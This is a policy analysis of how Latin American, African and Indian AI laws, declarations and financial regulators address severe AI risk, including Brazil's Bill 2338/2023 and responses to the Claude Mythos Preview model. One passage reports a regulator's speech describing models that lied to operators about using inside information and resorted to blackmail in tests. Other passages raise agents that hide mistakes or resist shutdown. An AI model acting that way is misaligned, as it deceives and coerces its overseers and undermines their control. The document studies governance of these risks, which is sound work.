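On the eve of an election, a fake recording of an official announcing that the vote has been cancelled might circulate in several countries. A good playbook would specify in advance who checks the recording, who contacts the social media companies and who tells voters. Some of those arrangements would also help if a faulty AI agent disrupted payments across the region, because governments would already know whom to call. But a disinformation specialist probably couldn't tell a bank how to isolate the agent,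 so the playbook would need new instructions and the group would need different experts.

Outside reaction to the summit did not focus on this gap. Federico Lecumberry, a machine learning professor in Uruguay, welcomed the work on disinformation but noted that the agreement did not include the word "sovereignty". The ministers in Montevideo had described their roadmap as a way to strengthen the region's digital sovereignty. Luciana Benotti, a language model researcher in Argentina, warned that AI tools could homogenise thinking and erase regional historical memory, and that AI was worsening the exploitation of workers. Neither is reported to have raised loss of control.

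The Dominican Republic will chair the working group for 2026–2027, according to DiarioDigitalRD's *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The group is now permanent and can periodically update the roadmap's products, and ministers can approve new initiatives at their annual summits. The ministers could therefore add work on severe risk in 2027 without creating another institution.

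| Declaration | Governments | Wording on safety | Who does the work | Loss of control and biological misuse | AI disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santiago, 2023 | 20 | "seguro, ético y responsable" | Working group under Chile | Absent | Absent |
| Cartagena, 2024 | 17 | "ética, segura y responsable" | No new body | Absent | Absent |
| Montevideo, 2024 | 20 | "la ética, la seguridad y la equidad" | Working group under Uruguay | Absent | Acted on, through the roadmap |
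| Santo Domingo, 2026 | More than 20 | None in the OECD's summary | Working group under the Dominican Republic | Absent (provisional) | Acted on |

### Later agreements in Madrid and São Paulo

In November 2026, governments returned to Cartagena's idea of building models for the region. ABC Color's *Iberoamérica crea una alianza para impulsar una inteligencia artificial propia* (2026) reports that twenty Ibero-American countries launched an AI alliance in Madrid, with voluntary contributions of up to €500,000 a year. Argentina and Paraguay, which had taken part in Cartagena, did not join.

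The alliance will support shared data, computing power and models in the region's languages, building on projects such as Chile's LATAM GPT and Brazil's SoberanIA. In an accompanying declaration, the countries recognised challenges to rights, sustainability, inclusion, security and privacy, according to Europa Press' *Los países iberoamericanos acuerdan en Madrid la Alianza Iberoamericana de IA* (2026). The commitments reported under these broad headings concern cybersecurity, bias and age-appropriate online environments.

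On 2 December, Latin American and Caribbean countries adopted another regional agenda, eLAC2028, in São Paulo. Its 36 goals cover capacity, the conditions for building AI infrastructure, and economic and social change, according to 24 Horas' *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* (2026). Marco Llinás of the UN's economic commission for the region, which coordinates the agenda, wants countries to use several AI suppliers rather than depend on one. This would make it easier to switch if one company's model became unsafe, but would help much less if competing models had the same flaw.

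## National laws and strategies in Latin America

The regional declarations are not binding, so any enforceable duty has to come from national law. Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 would require developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to document their tests, and any risks they could not remove, before selling the models. The bill calls the danger from such models "systemic risk", a term also used in European Union law, but it defines the term by effects on people's rights, while the European definition starts from what a model can do. Neither the bill's risk tiers nor its duties for general-purpose models describe an AI system that people cannot stop.

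### A bill waiting in the Chamber of Deputies

Senator Rodrigo Pacheco's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023) proposed general rules for developing and using AI responsibly. Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur (the senator who drafts the committee's version), rewrote the bill several times in 2024. DataGuidance reported that his committee approved the result on 5 December. The full Senate passed an amended version that month. Four senators opposed the bill, which went to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, in March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*).

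A special committee of the Chamber held twelve public hearings between May and September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a digital rights organisation. Progress then slowed, and on 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because the Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his report. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reports that Motta also wanted an understanding with the Senate first. Such an understanding matters because any changes the deputies make have to go back to the senators.

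In July, Congress postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal* (2026). Ribeiro discussed AI governance and cybersecurity at a forum in Brasília on 25 November (PB Agora, *Aguinaldo Ribeiro debate governança da inteligência artificial e cibersegurança durante fórum*, 2026). The bill still seems to be awaiting its vote, which would make the Senate's December 2024 text the latest version either house has approved.

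Ribeiro may change it considerably. In June he argued for a "living law" on AI, according to PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026). He presumably meant one that regulators can update as the technology changes, which could let them add dangers the senators left out. The deputies also have a companion government bill that would set up the regulatory system.

### Bans, high-risk uses and everything else

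The bill has three tiers. It prohibits some uses of AI as "excessive risk", imposes extra duties on high-risk uses and leaves the rest with few obligations. The prohibited systems are those that:

- aim to make people behave in ways that harm their own or others' health, safety or fundamental rights;
- exploit people's vulnerabilities with similar results;
- assess the risk of someone committing a crime from personality or past behaviour;
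- let public authorities score people for access to services in an illegitimate or disproportionate way;
- serve as autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention;
- make it possible to produce material depicting child sexual abuse;
- identify people by biometrics in public places in real time, apart from several exceptions for police and courts.

Campos Thomaz's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's guide to the approved version, lists the same seven subjects, which do not include cyberattacks or biological weapons.

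The first ban could cover mass manipulation, but only if someone intended it. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of digital rights groups, asked legislators to delete the words "com o propósito de" (for the purpose of), arguing that intent is subjective and hard to prove and that the law should target the harm. This objection matters more for AI systems that act on their own. If a chatbot learned to manipulate millions of users because that kept them talking, its developer might truthfully say that nobody intended the manipulation.

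The drafters avoided that weakness in the ban on child abuse material. Gomes explained in *Complementação de Voto* that the ban applies to any system that makes producing such material possible, whatever the developer's intention, so it depends on the system's capability. Legislators could add a similar one-line clause for systems that make it possible to produce a biological weapon, but they would have to specify how much help counts, since a good biology textbook also helps a little.

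The ban on autonomous weapons is narrower than it looks, because the bill exempts systems developed and used solely for national defence.

In the committee text, the high-risk tier covers thirteen uses, including recruitment, medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles, border control and decisions on access to essential services. Senators removed social media algorithms from the list before passing the bill, according to MundoCoop. Another item covers safety devices in critical infrastructure such as water and electricity networks, but Gomes's wording includes a device only if it is not decisive for how the service runs. This would exclude the systems that could do the most damage. It is probably a drafting error, and is easy to correct.

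### Systemic risk without a capability test

The bill defines systemic risk as potential harm from AI that is both general-purpose and generative, if that harm would have "a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights". Gomes's committee text and the version sent to the Chamber (Brazilian National Congress, 2024) use the same wording. At a Chamber hearing in July 2025, Batista still quoted this definition in *Contribuições ao PL 2338/2023* (2025) and proposed three more to accompany it.

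The bill defines a general-purpose system as one built on a model that was trained on large datasets and can do a wide variety of tasks. Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, had proposed a very similar definition in May 2024, according to DataGuidance's *Brazil*. The bill's definition is based on the range of tasks a system can do, not how well it does them. A modest customer-service chatbot and the most capable model in the world can both qualify, so the bill has no category for frontier AI.

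The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also uses the term "systemic risk", but ties it to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The Act presumes a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Such a risk could spread at scale and harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Brazilian drafters kept the term and the reference to fundamental rights but left out the capabilities, the threshold and the other harms.

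As written, the definition still covers catastrophes. Brazil's constitution protects life, health and security, and a pandemic started with an AI model's help would violate all three on an enormous scale. The definition also includes the word "potential", so it can apply before anyone has died.

The Brazilian definition could miss serious risks because someone must first foresee a particular effect on rights, and the most worrying abilities of new models are often ones their developers did not expect. A capability threshold requires developers to look for dangers before they know what those dangers are. The European threshold is crude, since developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computing, but it applies even if no one has foreseen a specific harm.

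### Duties for general-purpose models, and a missing item

Before selling a general-purpose model with systemic risk, the developer would have to describe it, document the tests used to identify and manage reasonably foreseeable risks, and record the risks that remain. Other duties concern lawful training data, a public summary of that data, energy efficiency and usable technical instructions. These duties would also apply to open-source models. The regulator could simplify or waive any of them according to the risk and the state of the technology.

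This list closely follows one that the European Parliament proposed for "foundation models" in June 2023, before negotiators settled the final AI Act. Both cover foreseeable risks, risks that the developer cannot mitigate, data governance, energy use and "intelligible" instructions, and both apply to models under free licences. But Gomes's list has no equivalent of the Parliament's requirement that models reach appropriate levels of predictability, "corrigibility", safety and cybersecurity, with independent experts helping to evaluate them. That requirement came closest to addressing loss of control, because corrigibility means that people can correct a system.

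### Classifying a model that can attack a power grid

Suppose a Californian developer has a model that can find unknown flaws in the software controlling a power grid and write code to exploit them. The developer plans to sell access to the model in Brazil as a programming assistant.

The bill doesn't apply while the developer tests the model in its own laboratory, because it exempts research and testing before release unless the tests take place in real conditions. If the model broke out of a test environment and reached a Brazilian network, the company could argue that it had never put the model on the market. Most experiments on loss of control so far have taken place before release.

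When the developer prepares to sell the model, it must assess the level of risk. None of the seven bans applies, because none covers hacking. Developers must also take steps to stop people from using their systems for banned purposes, but this duty doesn't cover an attack on the grid, because hacking isn't a banned purpose.

The high-risk tier also fits badly, because it classifies AI by use and programming assistance isn't a listed use. A grid operator's use of the model as a safety device might fall into the tier, but an attacker's use of the same model to shut the grid down would not. Regulators could add a category, and one criterion they may use is "alto potencial danoso sistêmico" (high potential for systemic harm), with cybersecurity as an example. They would first have to hold a public consultation and analyse the regulatory impact, which could take longer than the developer needs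 to release its next model.

The remaining category is systemic risk, and the model should qualify because a blackout lasting weeks would endanger life and health. However, the developer makes the first assessment and considers the uses that are "reasonably expected". It could say that it expects customers to use the model to write software and that its terms of service prohibit attacks on grids. A regulator would have a strong reply, since criminals' interest in such a model is easy to foresee. The most defensible result is that the model carries systemic risk but is neither banned nor high-risk.

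The developer would then document its tests and the remaining danger, and could go on to sell the model. A separate duty requires developers of all generative models sold commercially to adopt measures to identify, analyse and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment and the integrity of information. This duty may do more than the systemic-risk rules, because a regulator could use it to require models to refuse requests for attack code. But neither provision sets a level of danger above which a developer must keep a model off the market.

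External oversight is also uncertain. The ANPD, which would coordinate the regulatory system, could audit high-risk systems and those with significant legal effects. This power doesn't explicitly cover systemic risk, so the developer could contest an audit.

If someone used the model to cause a blackout, the bill would require "agentes de IA" to report the incident. The term means companies that develop, distribute or deploy AI, not software that acts on its own. Reportable incidents include threats to life and interruptions to critical infrastructure. Authorities could order steps to reverse or limit the damage. The bill leaves the reporting deadline to later regulation.

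Disruption of critical infrastructure therefore scores "acted on" on the four-step scale, because companies would be required to report it. AI-assisted cyberattack scores "named", because cybersecurity appears as an example of systemic harm, with no explanation of how an attack might happen. Biological misuse scores "absent".

### The closest the bill comes to loss of control

Regulators deciding whether to add a use to the high-risk list may consider whether a system's opacity "dificulte significativamente o seu controle ou supervisão" (significantly hinders its control or supervision) and whether the harm is reversible. Together, these criteria would support classifying an AI agent that resists shutdown as high-risk.

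It is less clear that the drafters had such a system in mind. The criterion concerns transparency and auditing, and most naturally describes a credit-scoring model whose decisions nobody can follow. A system can be opaque without escaping control. Because the passage could be read either way, loss of control is scored "absent", though "named" would be defensible.

The bill's rule on human supervision is more practical. People in charge of a high-risk system should be able to understand it, intervene in it and give priority to managing irreversible impacts. That would help if an AI agent were about to cut off a city's water. But the bill weakens the rule by not requiring supervision if it proves impossible or takes disproportionate effort, in which case the company must adopt effective alternatives. This exception is reasonable for a harmless system, but it doesn't require companies to switch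 off a dangerous system that people cannot supervise, which is usually the sensible response.

Gomes rejected an amendment that would have taken AI systems used in courts off the high-risk list if a human supervised them, arguing that operators can trust AI too much and fail to question its results. India's guidelines rely on human review but don't address this problem, which is more serious when a system is trying to mislead its reviewer.

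### What changed between drafts

The original bill, Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023), covered systemic risk more broadly. Its principles included preventing systemic risks from intentional or unintentional uses of AI and from its unforeseen effects. In 2024 the drafters shortened this to preventing "risks and damages", and later brought systemic risk back with its present, narrower meaning.

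| Subject | Before | After the 2024 revisions | Effect on coverage of severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle on prevention | Systemic risks, including unintentional uses and unforeseen effects | Risks and damages in general | Weaker |
| General-purpose models | No duties based on systemic risk | Tests and remaining risks documented before sale | Stronger |
| Research and testing before release | Narrower exemption | Exempt, except for tests in real conditions | Weaker |
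| Preliminary risk assessment | Required | Good practice; still required for general-purpose and generative systems | Little change for frontier models |
| Social media algorithms | High-risk | Not on the list the Senate approved | Weaker on mass manipulation |

The new rules on general-purpose models may matter more than the sentence the drafters cut, because a duty is easier to enforce than a principle. The wider research exemption is a more serious loss. Gomes also contradicted himself by widening it. He refused to exclude the development stage from the bill, calling its coverage of every stage part of a delicate balance, but he explained the wider exemption by saying that the law mainly regulates how people use and apply AI.

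### The case for the bill and the objections

Gomes presented his final version as more favourable to innovation. He wanted regulators to intervene mostly after problems appear and to update the high-risk list without waiting for Congress. He contrasted this with the "precautionary" European approach, which he criticised as disproportionate and static, citing Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. He also argued that countries of the Global South should share in AI's benefits, not only its risks.

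The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, CGI.br, supported the basic design because obligations increase with risk. Most ordinary software would have few and simple obligations. This is a good reason for tiers, and it is consistent with Congress adding a stricter tier for a handful of frontier models, whose developers can easily afford the cost.

Business groups object that the bill is still too burdensome. The national industry confederation, Google and Meta resisted it in the Senate, according to Brasil de Fato. Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) published an argument that the law could create uncertainty instead of the certainty it is meant to provide, burdening start-ups and exposing companies to strict and joint liability, under which a victim need not prove fault and can claim from any company involved. The worry about start-ups is fair, though the bill allows lighter rules for innovative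 projects. The complaint about liability is weaker, because Gomes's text mostly leaves claims under the existing consumer and civil codes. However, it requires judges to shift the burden of proof to the company when the way an AI system works would make the case too hard for the victim to prove.

Rights groups think the drafters conceded too much. Data Privacy Brasil's *The artificial intelligence legislation in Brazil* describes how Gomes removed worker protections, including provisions on mass layoffs, at the industry confederation's request.

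This criticism is mostly about rights, jobs and costs. On catastrophic risk, the strongest objection is to Gomes's preference for acting after the fact, which, like Kenya's plan to start with soft regulation, would come too late to prevent irreversible harm. The bill does require some work before release, but the developer carries out and judges that work itself, and may sell the model regardless of the results.

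### Chile, Colombia, Peru and Mexico

The main Chilean and Peruvian instruments, like Brazil's, classify AI by use. The Chilean government's bill of May 2024 borrows the European risk tiers, from unacceptable risk down to no evident risk. Peru's Law 31814 of 2023 mainly aims to promote AI for economic and social development. Its September 2025 regulation adds categories of prohibited and high-risk uses, and the country's 2026–2030 strategy coordinates the work of state bodies.

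Colombia chose a national AI policy instead of a law. The policy, CONPES 4144 of February 2025, directs the government's own departments and includes risk mitigation as one of its strands. In Mexico, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI proposals by 2025, so a single alarming or reassuring clause would be weak evidence of the country's position.

These outlines are not detailed enough to place any of the four countries on the scale. A tier called "unacceptable risk" could cover only social scoring and manipulative advertising, and "risk mitigation" is as vague for Colombia as it was for Rwanda. Chile's legislators also face a problem that Brazil's drafters left unsolved, which is how to classify a general-purpose model that has no single use.

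## Large-scale misuse across the documents

Brazil's bill gives cybersecurity as an example of systemic harm but does not cover biological weapons. The main African and Indian texts all mention AI-assisted cyberattack, and most make some body responsible for dealing with it, but none covers misuse of AI to make biological weapons.

This largely supports the suspicion that these governments treat disinformation and cyberattack as present dangers and leave out weapons of mass destruction. The Latin American ministers are a partial exception, because they organised against disinformation but not cyberattack. Autonomous weapons don't fit the pattern either, because African and Latin American governments have discussed them at some length, but mostly outside their AI strategies.

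| Type of misuse | Texts that go furthest | Step on the scale | Who would respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass disinformation | Montevideo roadmap, *Santo Domingo Declaration*, African Union strategy, Brazil's bill | Acted on | Latin American specialist group; a planned African centre of excellence; developers of generative models in Brazil |
| Cyberattack on vital systems | African Union strategy, Kenya's strategy, India's guidelines | Acted on | The same African centre; Kenya's proposed task force; CERT-In, India's computer emergency team |
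| Biological and chemical weapons | None | Absent | Nobody |
| Autonomous weapons | Brazil's bill | Acted on, with an exemption for defence | Brazilian regulators |
| Mass surveillance and fraud | Brazil's bill on biometric identification; India's guidelines on impersonation | Acted on | Brazilian regulators; Indian police and courts under existing laws |

"Acted on" is a low standard here, since the African centre and Kenya's task force were only proposals when the drafters assigned them these tasks.

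### Disinformation

The African Union strategy devotes one of its fifteen action areas to "information integrity". It warns that generative AI helps spread falsehoods and hate speech that damage social cohesion, economies and democracies. Most of its proposed remedies are educational. The Union would finish a regional framework for media literacy with UNESCO's support, train officials, and run campaigns to stop people from accidentally sharing false content. The strategy also recommends a legal framework for digital platforms but doesn't specify what platforms would have to do.

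Media literacy training would do little against a sudden, coordinated campaign, though it is a sensible answer to a steady flow of rumours. Suppose someone used AI to send each of millions of voters a different false message, in the voter's own language, two days before an election. There would be no time to train voters, and fact-checkers might never see most of the messages. Governments would need people who could spot the pattern quickly and knew whom to call.

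Morocco's foreign minister, Nasser Bourita, called for African monitoring, early warning and rapid response systems, particularly against information manipulation, at a ministerial meeting of the African Union's Peace and Security Council (APA News, *Morocco advocates AI for peace and security*). The idea resembles the Santo Domingo specialist group and its playbook. It may also help explain Morocco's reputation for caution about AI, because the dangers Bourita stressed were manipulation and hate speech, which don't require a particularly advanced model.

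A government that can use a rapid-response body to have false content removed within hours can also use it to remove true content that embarrasses the government, and is most tempted to do so just before an election. The Latin American plan to include academics and international organisations in the body may reduce this risk a little.

### Cyberattack on vital systems

The African Union strategy cites an earlier African position on international law in cyberspace, which recognised cyberattacks as a growing threat to peace and security. The strategy calls for member states to upgrade their cybersecurity in line with the risks from AI and to develop tools for auditing and protecting information systems.

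The African Union Peace and Security Council had taken up the subject a month before ministers adopted the strategy. In its *Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1214 (2024)* (2024), the Council asked the African Union Commission to build AI into cyber defences to detect threats more efficiently. It also called on states to ratify the Malabo Convention, the Union's 2014 treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, which came into force in June 2023. Unlike almost everything else the Union has adopted on AI, the treaty binds the states that ratify it. The treaty's age is only a minor problem, because breaking into a hospital's computers can be a crime whether or not the attacker used AI.

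By April 2026, the African Union Peace and Security Council was more worried. Its *Communiqué PSC/MIN/COMM.1339 (2026)* expresses concern about cybercrime, disinformation, privacy violations, technology-facilitated violence and the "potential weaponization of AI". The same paragraph then turns to Africa's shortage of electricity, computing power, data and expertise, and calls for more capacity-building. Capacity matters for security, because a country without security engineers can't defend its power grid. But the engineers also have to be assigned to that job, and the paragraph doesn't ask anyone to prepare for an attack.

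India's guidelines can rely on an existing body, CERT-In, whose reporting rules would already cover an AI-assisted attack on a power company. Kenya would first have to set up its task force. Nigeria's draft strategy names AI-assisted attacks but does not assign responsibility for dealing with them, although Nigerian agencies do issue warnings about them.

### Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

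The table gives the results of a word search in four texts, using English or Spanish terms as appropriate.

| Text | Language | Biological, chemical and nuclear terms | Nearest passage on weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Union strategy, July 2024 | English | "Chemicals" once, as an industry | Autonomous weapons and the "broader weaponisation of AI" |
| African Union Peace and Security Council, June 2024 | English | None | AI in military operations and armed conflict |
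| African Union Peace and Security Council, April 2026 | English | None | "Potential weaponization of AI" |
| Parlatino's *Declaración*, July 2024 | Spanish | None | Autonomous weapons |

The Council used the word "weaponization" in connection with conflict settings, and a reader would more likely think of drones than of a chatbot that helps someone make a nerve agent, though the word could in principle include both.

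On closer reading, biological misuse also scores "absent" in the other main texts: India's guidelines, Kenya's strategy, Nigeria's draft, Brazil's bill and the four Latin American declarations, though the score for Santo Domingo is provisional. India's guidelines mention nuclear plants, but as infrastructure to protect from AI incidents, which is a separate concern from AI helping someone build a nuclear weapon.

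Governments may well deal with these weapons outside their AI strategies. Health and defence ministries prepare for outbreaks and chemical attacks, and many would find it odd to put that work in an AI strategy. But AI could change what they have to prepare for. A health ministry that assumes only a well-equipped laboratory could produce a dangerous pathogen needs to be told if a new model makes the task easier. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, the Union's public health agency, would be an obvious recipient of such a warning, but the African Union strategy doesn't provide for one.

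### Autonomous weapons

Latin American and Caribbean governments took a firm position on autonomous weapons eight months before the first ministerial declaration on AI. On 24 February 2023, 33 states issued the Belén communiqué, calling for immediate negotiations on a binding treaty on such weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Significant act of political leadership*. The communiqué itself is not binding.

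It came out of a conference on the social and humanitarian effects of such weapons, which Costa Rica's government organised with FUNPADEM, a local non-governmental organisation. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations* describes the conference as the region's first intergovernmental meeting on the subject. Regional bodies soon took up the issue. *Regulating autonomous weapons*, a speech to Caribbean states by an official of the International Committee of the Red Cross, mentions a resolution of the Organization of American States, a communiqué from the Central American Integration System and a resolution of the Central American Parliament, all from the same year.

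This work had little visible effect on the region's AI agenda. None of the eleven products in the Montevideo roadmap concerns weapons, most likely because different officials were involved. Diplomats prepared the Belén communiqué through consultations in New York and Geneva, while the roadmap came from a process built around UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Anyone who read only the AI declarations would underestimate how much these governments worry about autonomous weapons.

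Legislators brought the two subjects together in July 2024, at a Panama City conference of Parlatino, the Latin American and Caribbean parliament. Parlatino's declaration describes autonomous weapons as "un serio peligro a la paz y la seguridad" (a serious danger to peace and security). It gives no mechanism and assigns no task, so it scores "named".

The legislators also wanted an international convention on AI, and national rules that could prevent, detect in time or suspend systems whose dangers are considered "inaceptables" (unacceptable). The national rules may matter more for catastrophic risk than the sentence on weapons, because a power to suspend systems could apply to a general-purpose model that helped people make pathogens, although the legislators didn't mention that case. They also didn't say who would decide that a danger was unacceptable, or whether a country could suspend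 a model running on servers abroad.

Munasur's *Compromiso por un Desarrollo Ético y Equitativo de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) is a draft resolution in the name of Parlasur, the parliament of the Mercosur trade bloc. It expresses concern about AI misuse and global security but names no weapons. The text is on the website of an Argentine provincial legislature and looks like the product of a Model UN-style exercise. It probably doesn't belong with the other documents, and it should not count as an official Mercosur position without better evidence.

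The African Union has concentrated on rules for military AI rather than a treaty on autonomous weapons. In June 2024, its Peace and Security Council instructed the Union's special rapporteur on international law and cyberspace to prepare a common position on how the laws of war apply to AI. It also asked the Commission for frameworks to oversee the "responsible integration" of AI in military operations. Military AI in general therefore counts as "acted on". But in both requests the Council assumed that armies would use AI, and it left open whether a weapon may choose its own targets.

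In April 2026, the African Union Peace and Security Council moved somewhat closer to the Latin American position by advocating rules based on "meaningful human control". The same sentence in the Council's text refers to the laws of war, so the phrase is mainly about people deciding when to use force and isn't evidence that the Council was thinking about a frontier model escaping its developer.

Dersso and Habu point out that drones have already become weapons of choice in several African conflicts. This makes autonomous weapons a more urgent issue for Africa than for most of the states behind the Belén communiqué. India's guidelines list lethal autonomous weapons as a national security risk but do not make any body responsible for them.

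### Surveillance and fraud

Surveillance differs from the other types of misuse because the government that should respond may also be responsible for the harm. The African Union strategy lists illegal surveillance among its threats, although its drafters dropped a recommendation to regulate AI surveillance. The strategy does propose public registers of the AI systems in use in each member state, showing who might be affected, what incidents have occurred and how to complain. If a police force had to list its facial recognition system, journalists and courts would at least know it existed. But a state could leave out the systems it most wanted to hide.

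Brazil's bill is stricter. It bans real-time biometric identification in public places, but makes broad exceptions for police and courts, which are the bodies best placed to build a mass surveillance system.

Fraud is already common, and most governments can deal with it under existing law. Reported digital bank fraud in South Africa rose by 86% between 2023 and 2024, according to *Regulation and supervision of the financial sector* (Tshazibana, 2026). Fundi Tshazibana is a deputy governor of the country's central bank and heads its Prudential Authority, which supervises financial institutions. Even at that rate of growth, ordinary fraud is not catastrophic. The harm could be catastrophic if criminals or a hostile state disabled the payment system, and financial regulators in 2026 were worried about something closer to this.

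### The "Mythos moment"

In spring 2026, the American AI company Anthropic announced that it would give only a few trusted firms and institutions access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model was so effective at finding security flaws in major operating systems. The model could also produce working attacks on its own. Tshazibana called this the "Mythos moment".

Indian financial authorities responded within weeks. The Reserve Bank of India sent commercial banks an advisory on AI-accelerated cyber threats on 27 April and sent payment companies another on 1 June, according to KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI-Accelerated Cyber Threats and Related Safeguards* (2026). Finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman met senior bankers, the Reserve Bank and CERT-In. Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Triggers Bank Security Alarm, FM Sitharaman Steps In* reports that the authorities considered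 the risks unprecedented but believed the country's systems were secure. Financial services secretary Nagaraju urged banks to test their resilience continuously and rehearse their continuity plans, according to Business Today's *Here's what DFS Secretary Nagaraju says about banks' preparedness* (2026).

The most detailed response came from the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which regulates the stock market. SEBI's *Advisory on Emerging Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools for Vulnerability Detection* (2026), dated 5 May, names Mythos in its subject line. It sets up a task force to study the risks from such models, agree on a common response and share warnings. Its instructions to exchanges, brokers and funds include:

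- installing security updates immediately;
- speeding up their connection to a shared monitoring centre that runs around the clock;
- planning for defensive AI that can act autonomously.

SEBI was concerned that market participants depend on each other, so one breach could set off a chain of failures. This explains how an AI-assisted cyberattack could become a systemic disaster more clearly than India's AI guidelines do. On the four-step scale, the concern counts as "acted on" because it led to a task force, a mandate and instructions to firms.

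In South Africa, the Prudential Authority told financial institutions that frontier AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack that uses it, and makes simultaneous attacks on institutions that share technology more likely. The authority saw no immediate crisis, but wanted boards to decide in advance who could order containment and recovery. If an attack unfolds in minutes, there is no time to work out who is allowed to disconnect the payment system, for example.

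Besides misuse, Tshazibana's speech listed misalignment among five kinds of AI risk to finance, defining it as an AI system not behaving as its operators intend. She cited documented cases of models using inside information and lying to their operators about it, and of models resorting to blackmail in tests. She also wondered whether the humans "in the loop" would catch problems or would just be "sitting there to keep regulators happy". The speech therefore rates "explained" on misaligned AI, a step above Nigeria's draft strategy. The failures she described are mostly mild compared with catastrophic loss of control, but no African strategy discussed here describes the problem as clearly.

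Nigerian agencies were concerned about criminals already using AI. On 6 May the National Information Technology Development Agency warned that AI-powered malware called DeepLoad was targeting government agencies, banks, businesses and individuals (Azubuike, 2026, *NITDA raises fresh cyber alert over AI-powered DeepLoad malware*). ngCERT (2026), the national computer emergency team, linked a rise in serious incidents partly to AI-driven techniques and urged operators of critical infrastructure to fix known weaknesses. The central bank warned that a flaw in one institution or supplier could spread through the whole financial system (Arise News, *CBN warns cyberattack on one financial institution could trigger system-wide crisis*). These warnings concern the same kind of harm as the Indian and South African notices but are weaker evidence of a response to frontier models in particular.

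Brazil's central bank president, Gabriel Galípolo, opened a banking technology conference in 2026 by asking whether AI would end scarcity or threaten humanity's existence, according to Abranet's *Banco Central*. The question was general and did not directly concern hacking. Supervisors often advise banks in private, so the question is not evidence that Latin American regulators ignored Mythos.

Neither SEBI nor the Prudential Authority cited a national AI strategy. SEBI relied on its own cybersecurity framework and its powers under a 1992 law, and the Prudential Authority relied on an existing standard for cyber resilience. South Africa had no adopted AI policy to cite. India's guidelines recommend that existing regulators deal with risks in their own sectors, which is largely what SEBI did, but it could have done all of this without them.

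This approach was fast because nobody had to wait for a new institution or an AI law, but it covers only the financial sector. SEBI can't give instructions to a hospital or a water company, and an attacker looking for an easy target might choose one of those instead.

Defenders also need access to good tools. SEBI told firms to use suitable AI tools to look for weaknesses "where possible", but a broker in Mumbai had little prospect of getting Mythos while Anthropic restricted it to a few trusted organisations. An IMF paper on the model has a section on the "global security divide" and the exposure of emerging and developing economies. According to TechCentral's *Anthropic to brief financial regulators on Mythos AI risk* (2026), Anthropic planned to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries and central banks on which South Africa has two representatives.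 They could learn from the briefing which weaknesses to worry about, but South African banks would still need the tools and staff to fix them.

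## How the words safe, responsible and trustworthy are used

Financial regulators in India and South Africa relied on cybersecurity rules, rather than an AI safety programme, to respond to Claude Mythos Preview. India has an AI safety programme called "Safe and Trusted AI", which funds 13 research projects, mostly on bias, privacy and deepfakes, and none on keeping AI systems under human control. The name is consistent with the international texts that governments draw on, which use "safety" for all these subjects, so a reader can't tell from the word alone whether a government has considered catastrophic risk.

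### Four meanings of a safe system

Suppose a health ministry uses an AI agent to order medicines and send them to clinics. To decide whether the agent was safe, a frontier AI researcher would mainly look for serious harm that people might be unable to prevent. The researcher would check whether the agent would hide a mistake from officials, keep ordering after they told it to stop, or explain to a user how to make a poison. Much of this work belongs to alignment, which *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) defines as making an AI system's objectives and behaviour reliably match human intentions and values. The researcher would also care about ordinary errors, so even this meaning of "safe" isn't limited to catastrophe.

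Governments adopted a wider meaning of safety in UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021), which includes "safety and security" among its ten principles. UNESCO's summary page, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, clearly distinguishes safety risks ("unwanted harms") from security risks (vulnerabilities to attack), but "unwanted harms" has no minimum severity. The word "safety" therefore covers many mild cases as well as severe ones. An agent that resists shutdown is unsafe, and so is one that sends a village too few bandages because it learned from poor rural data.

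The Spanish draft of the UN General Assembly's *Aprovechar las oportunidades de sistemas seguros, protegidos y fiables de inteligencia artificial* (March 2024) defines "safe, secure and trustworthy" as a single phrase, with no separate definition of "safe". It describes such systems as non-military, centred on people, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive and responsible. They also respect human rights and international law, protect privacy and serve sustainable development. A ministry using this list to assess an AI agent would check whether it protects patients' data and serves every region. The list doesn't mention obeying an order to stop, though a careful official might decide that "reliable" includes it.

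The more practical parts of the draft UN General Assembly resolution encourage states to test systems and reduce risks before deployment, and to let users report misuse and incidents. They also call on states to stop using systems that cannot comply with international law or that pose undue risks to human rights. The draft comes closest to mentioning severe risk explicitly at the end of a long list of dangers, where accidents and "amenazas complejas de actores malintencionados" (complex threats from malicious actors) follow discrimination and threats to privacy. Human oversight mainly means reviewing automated decisions and giving people a way to challenge them.

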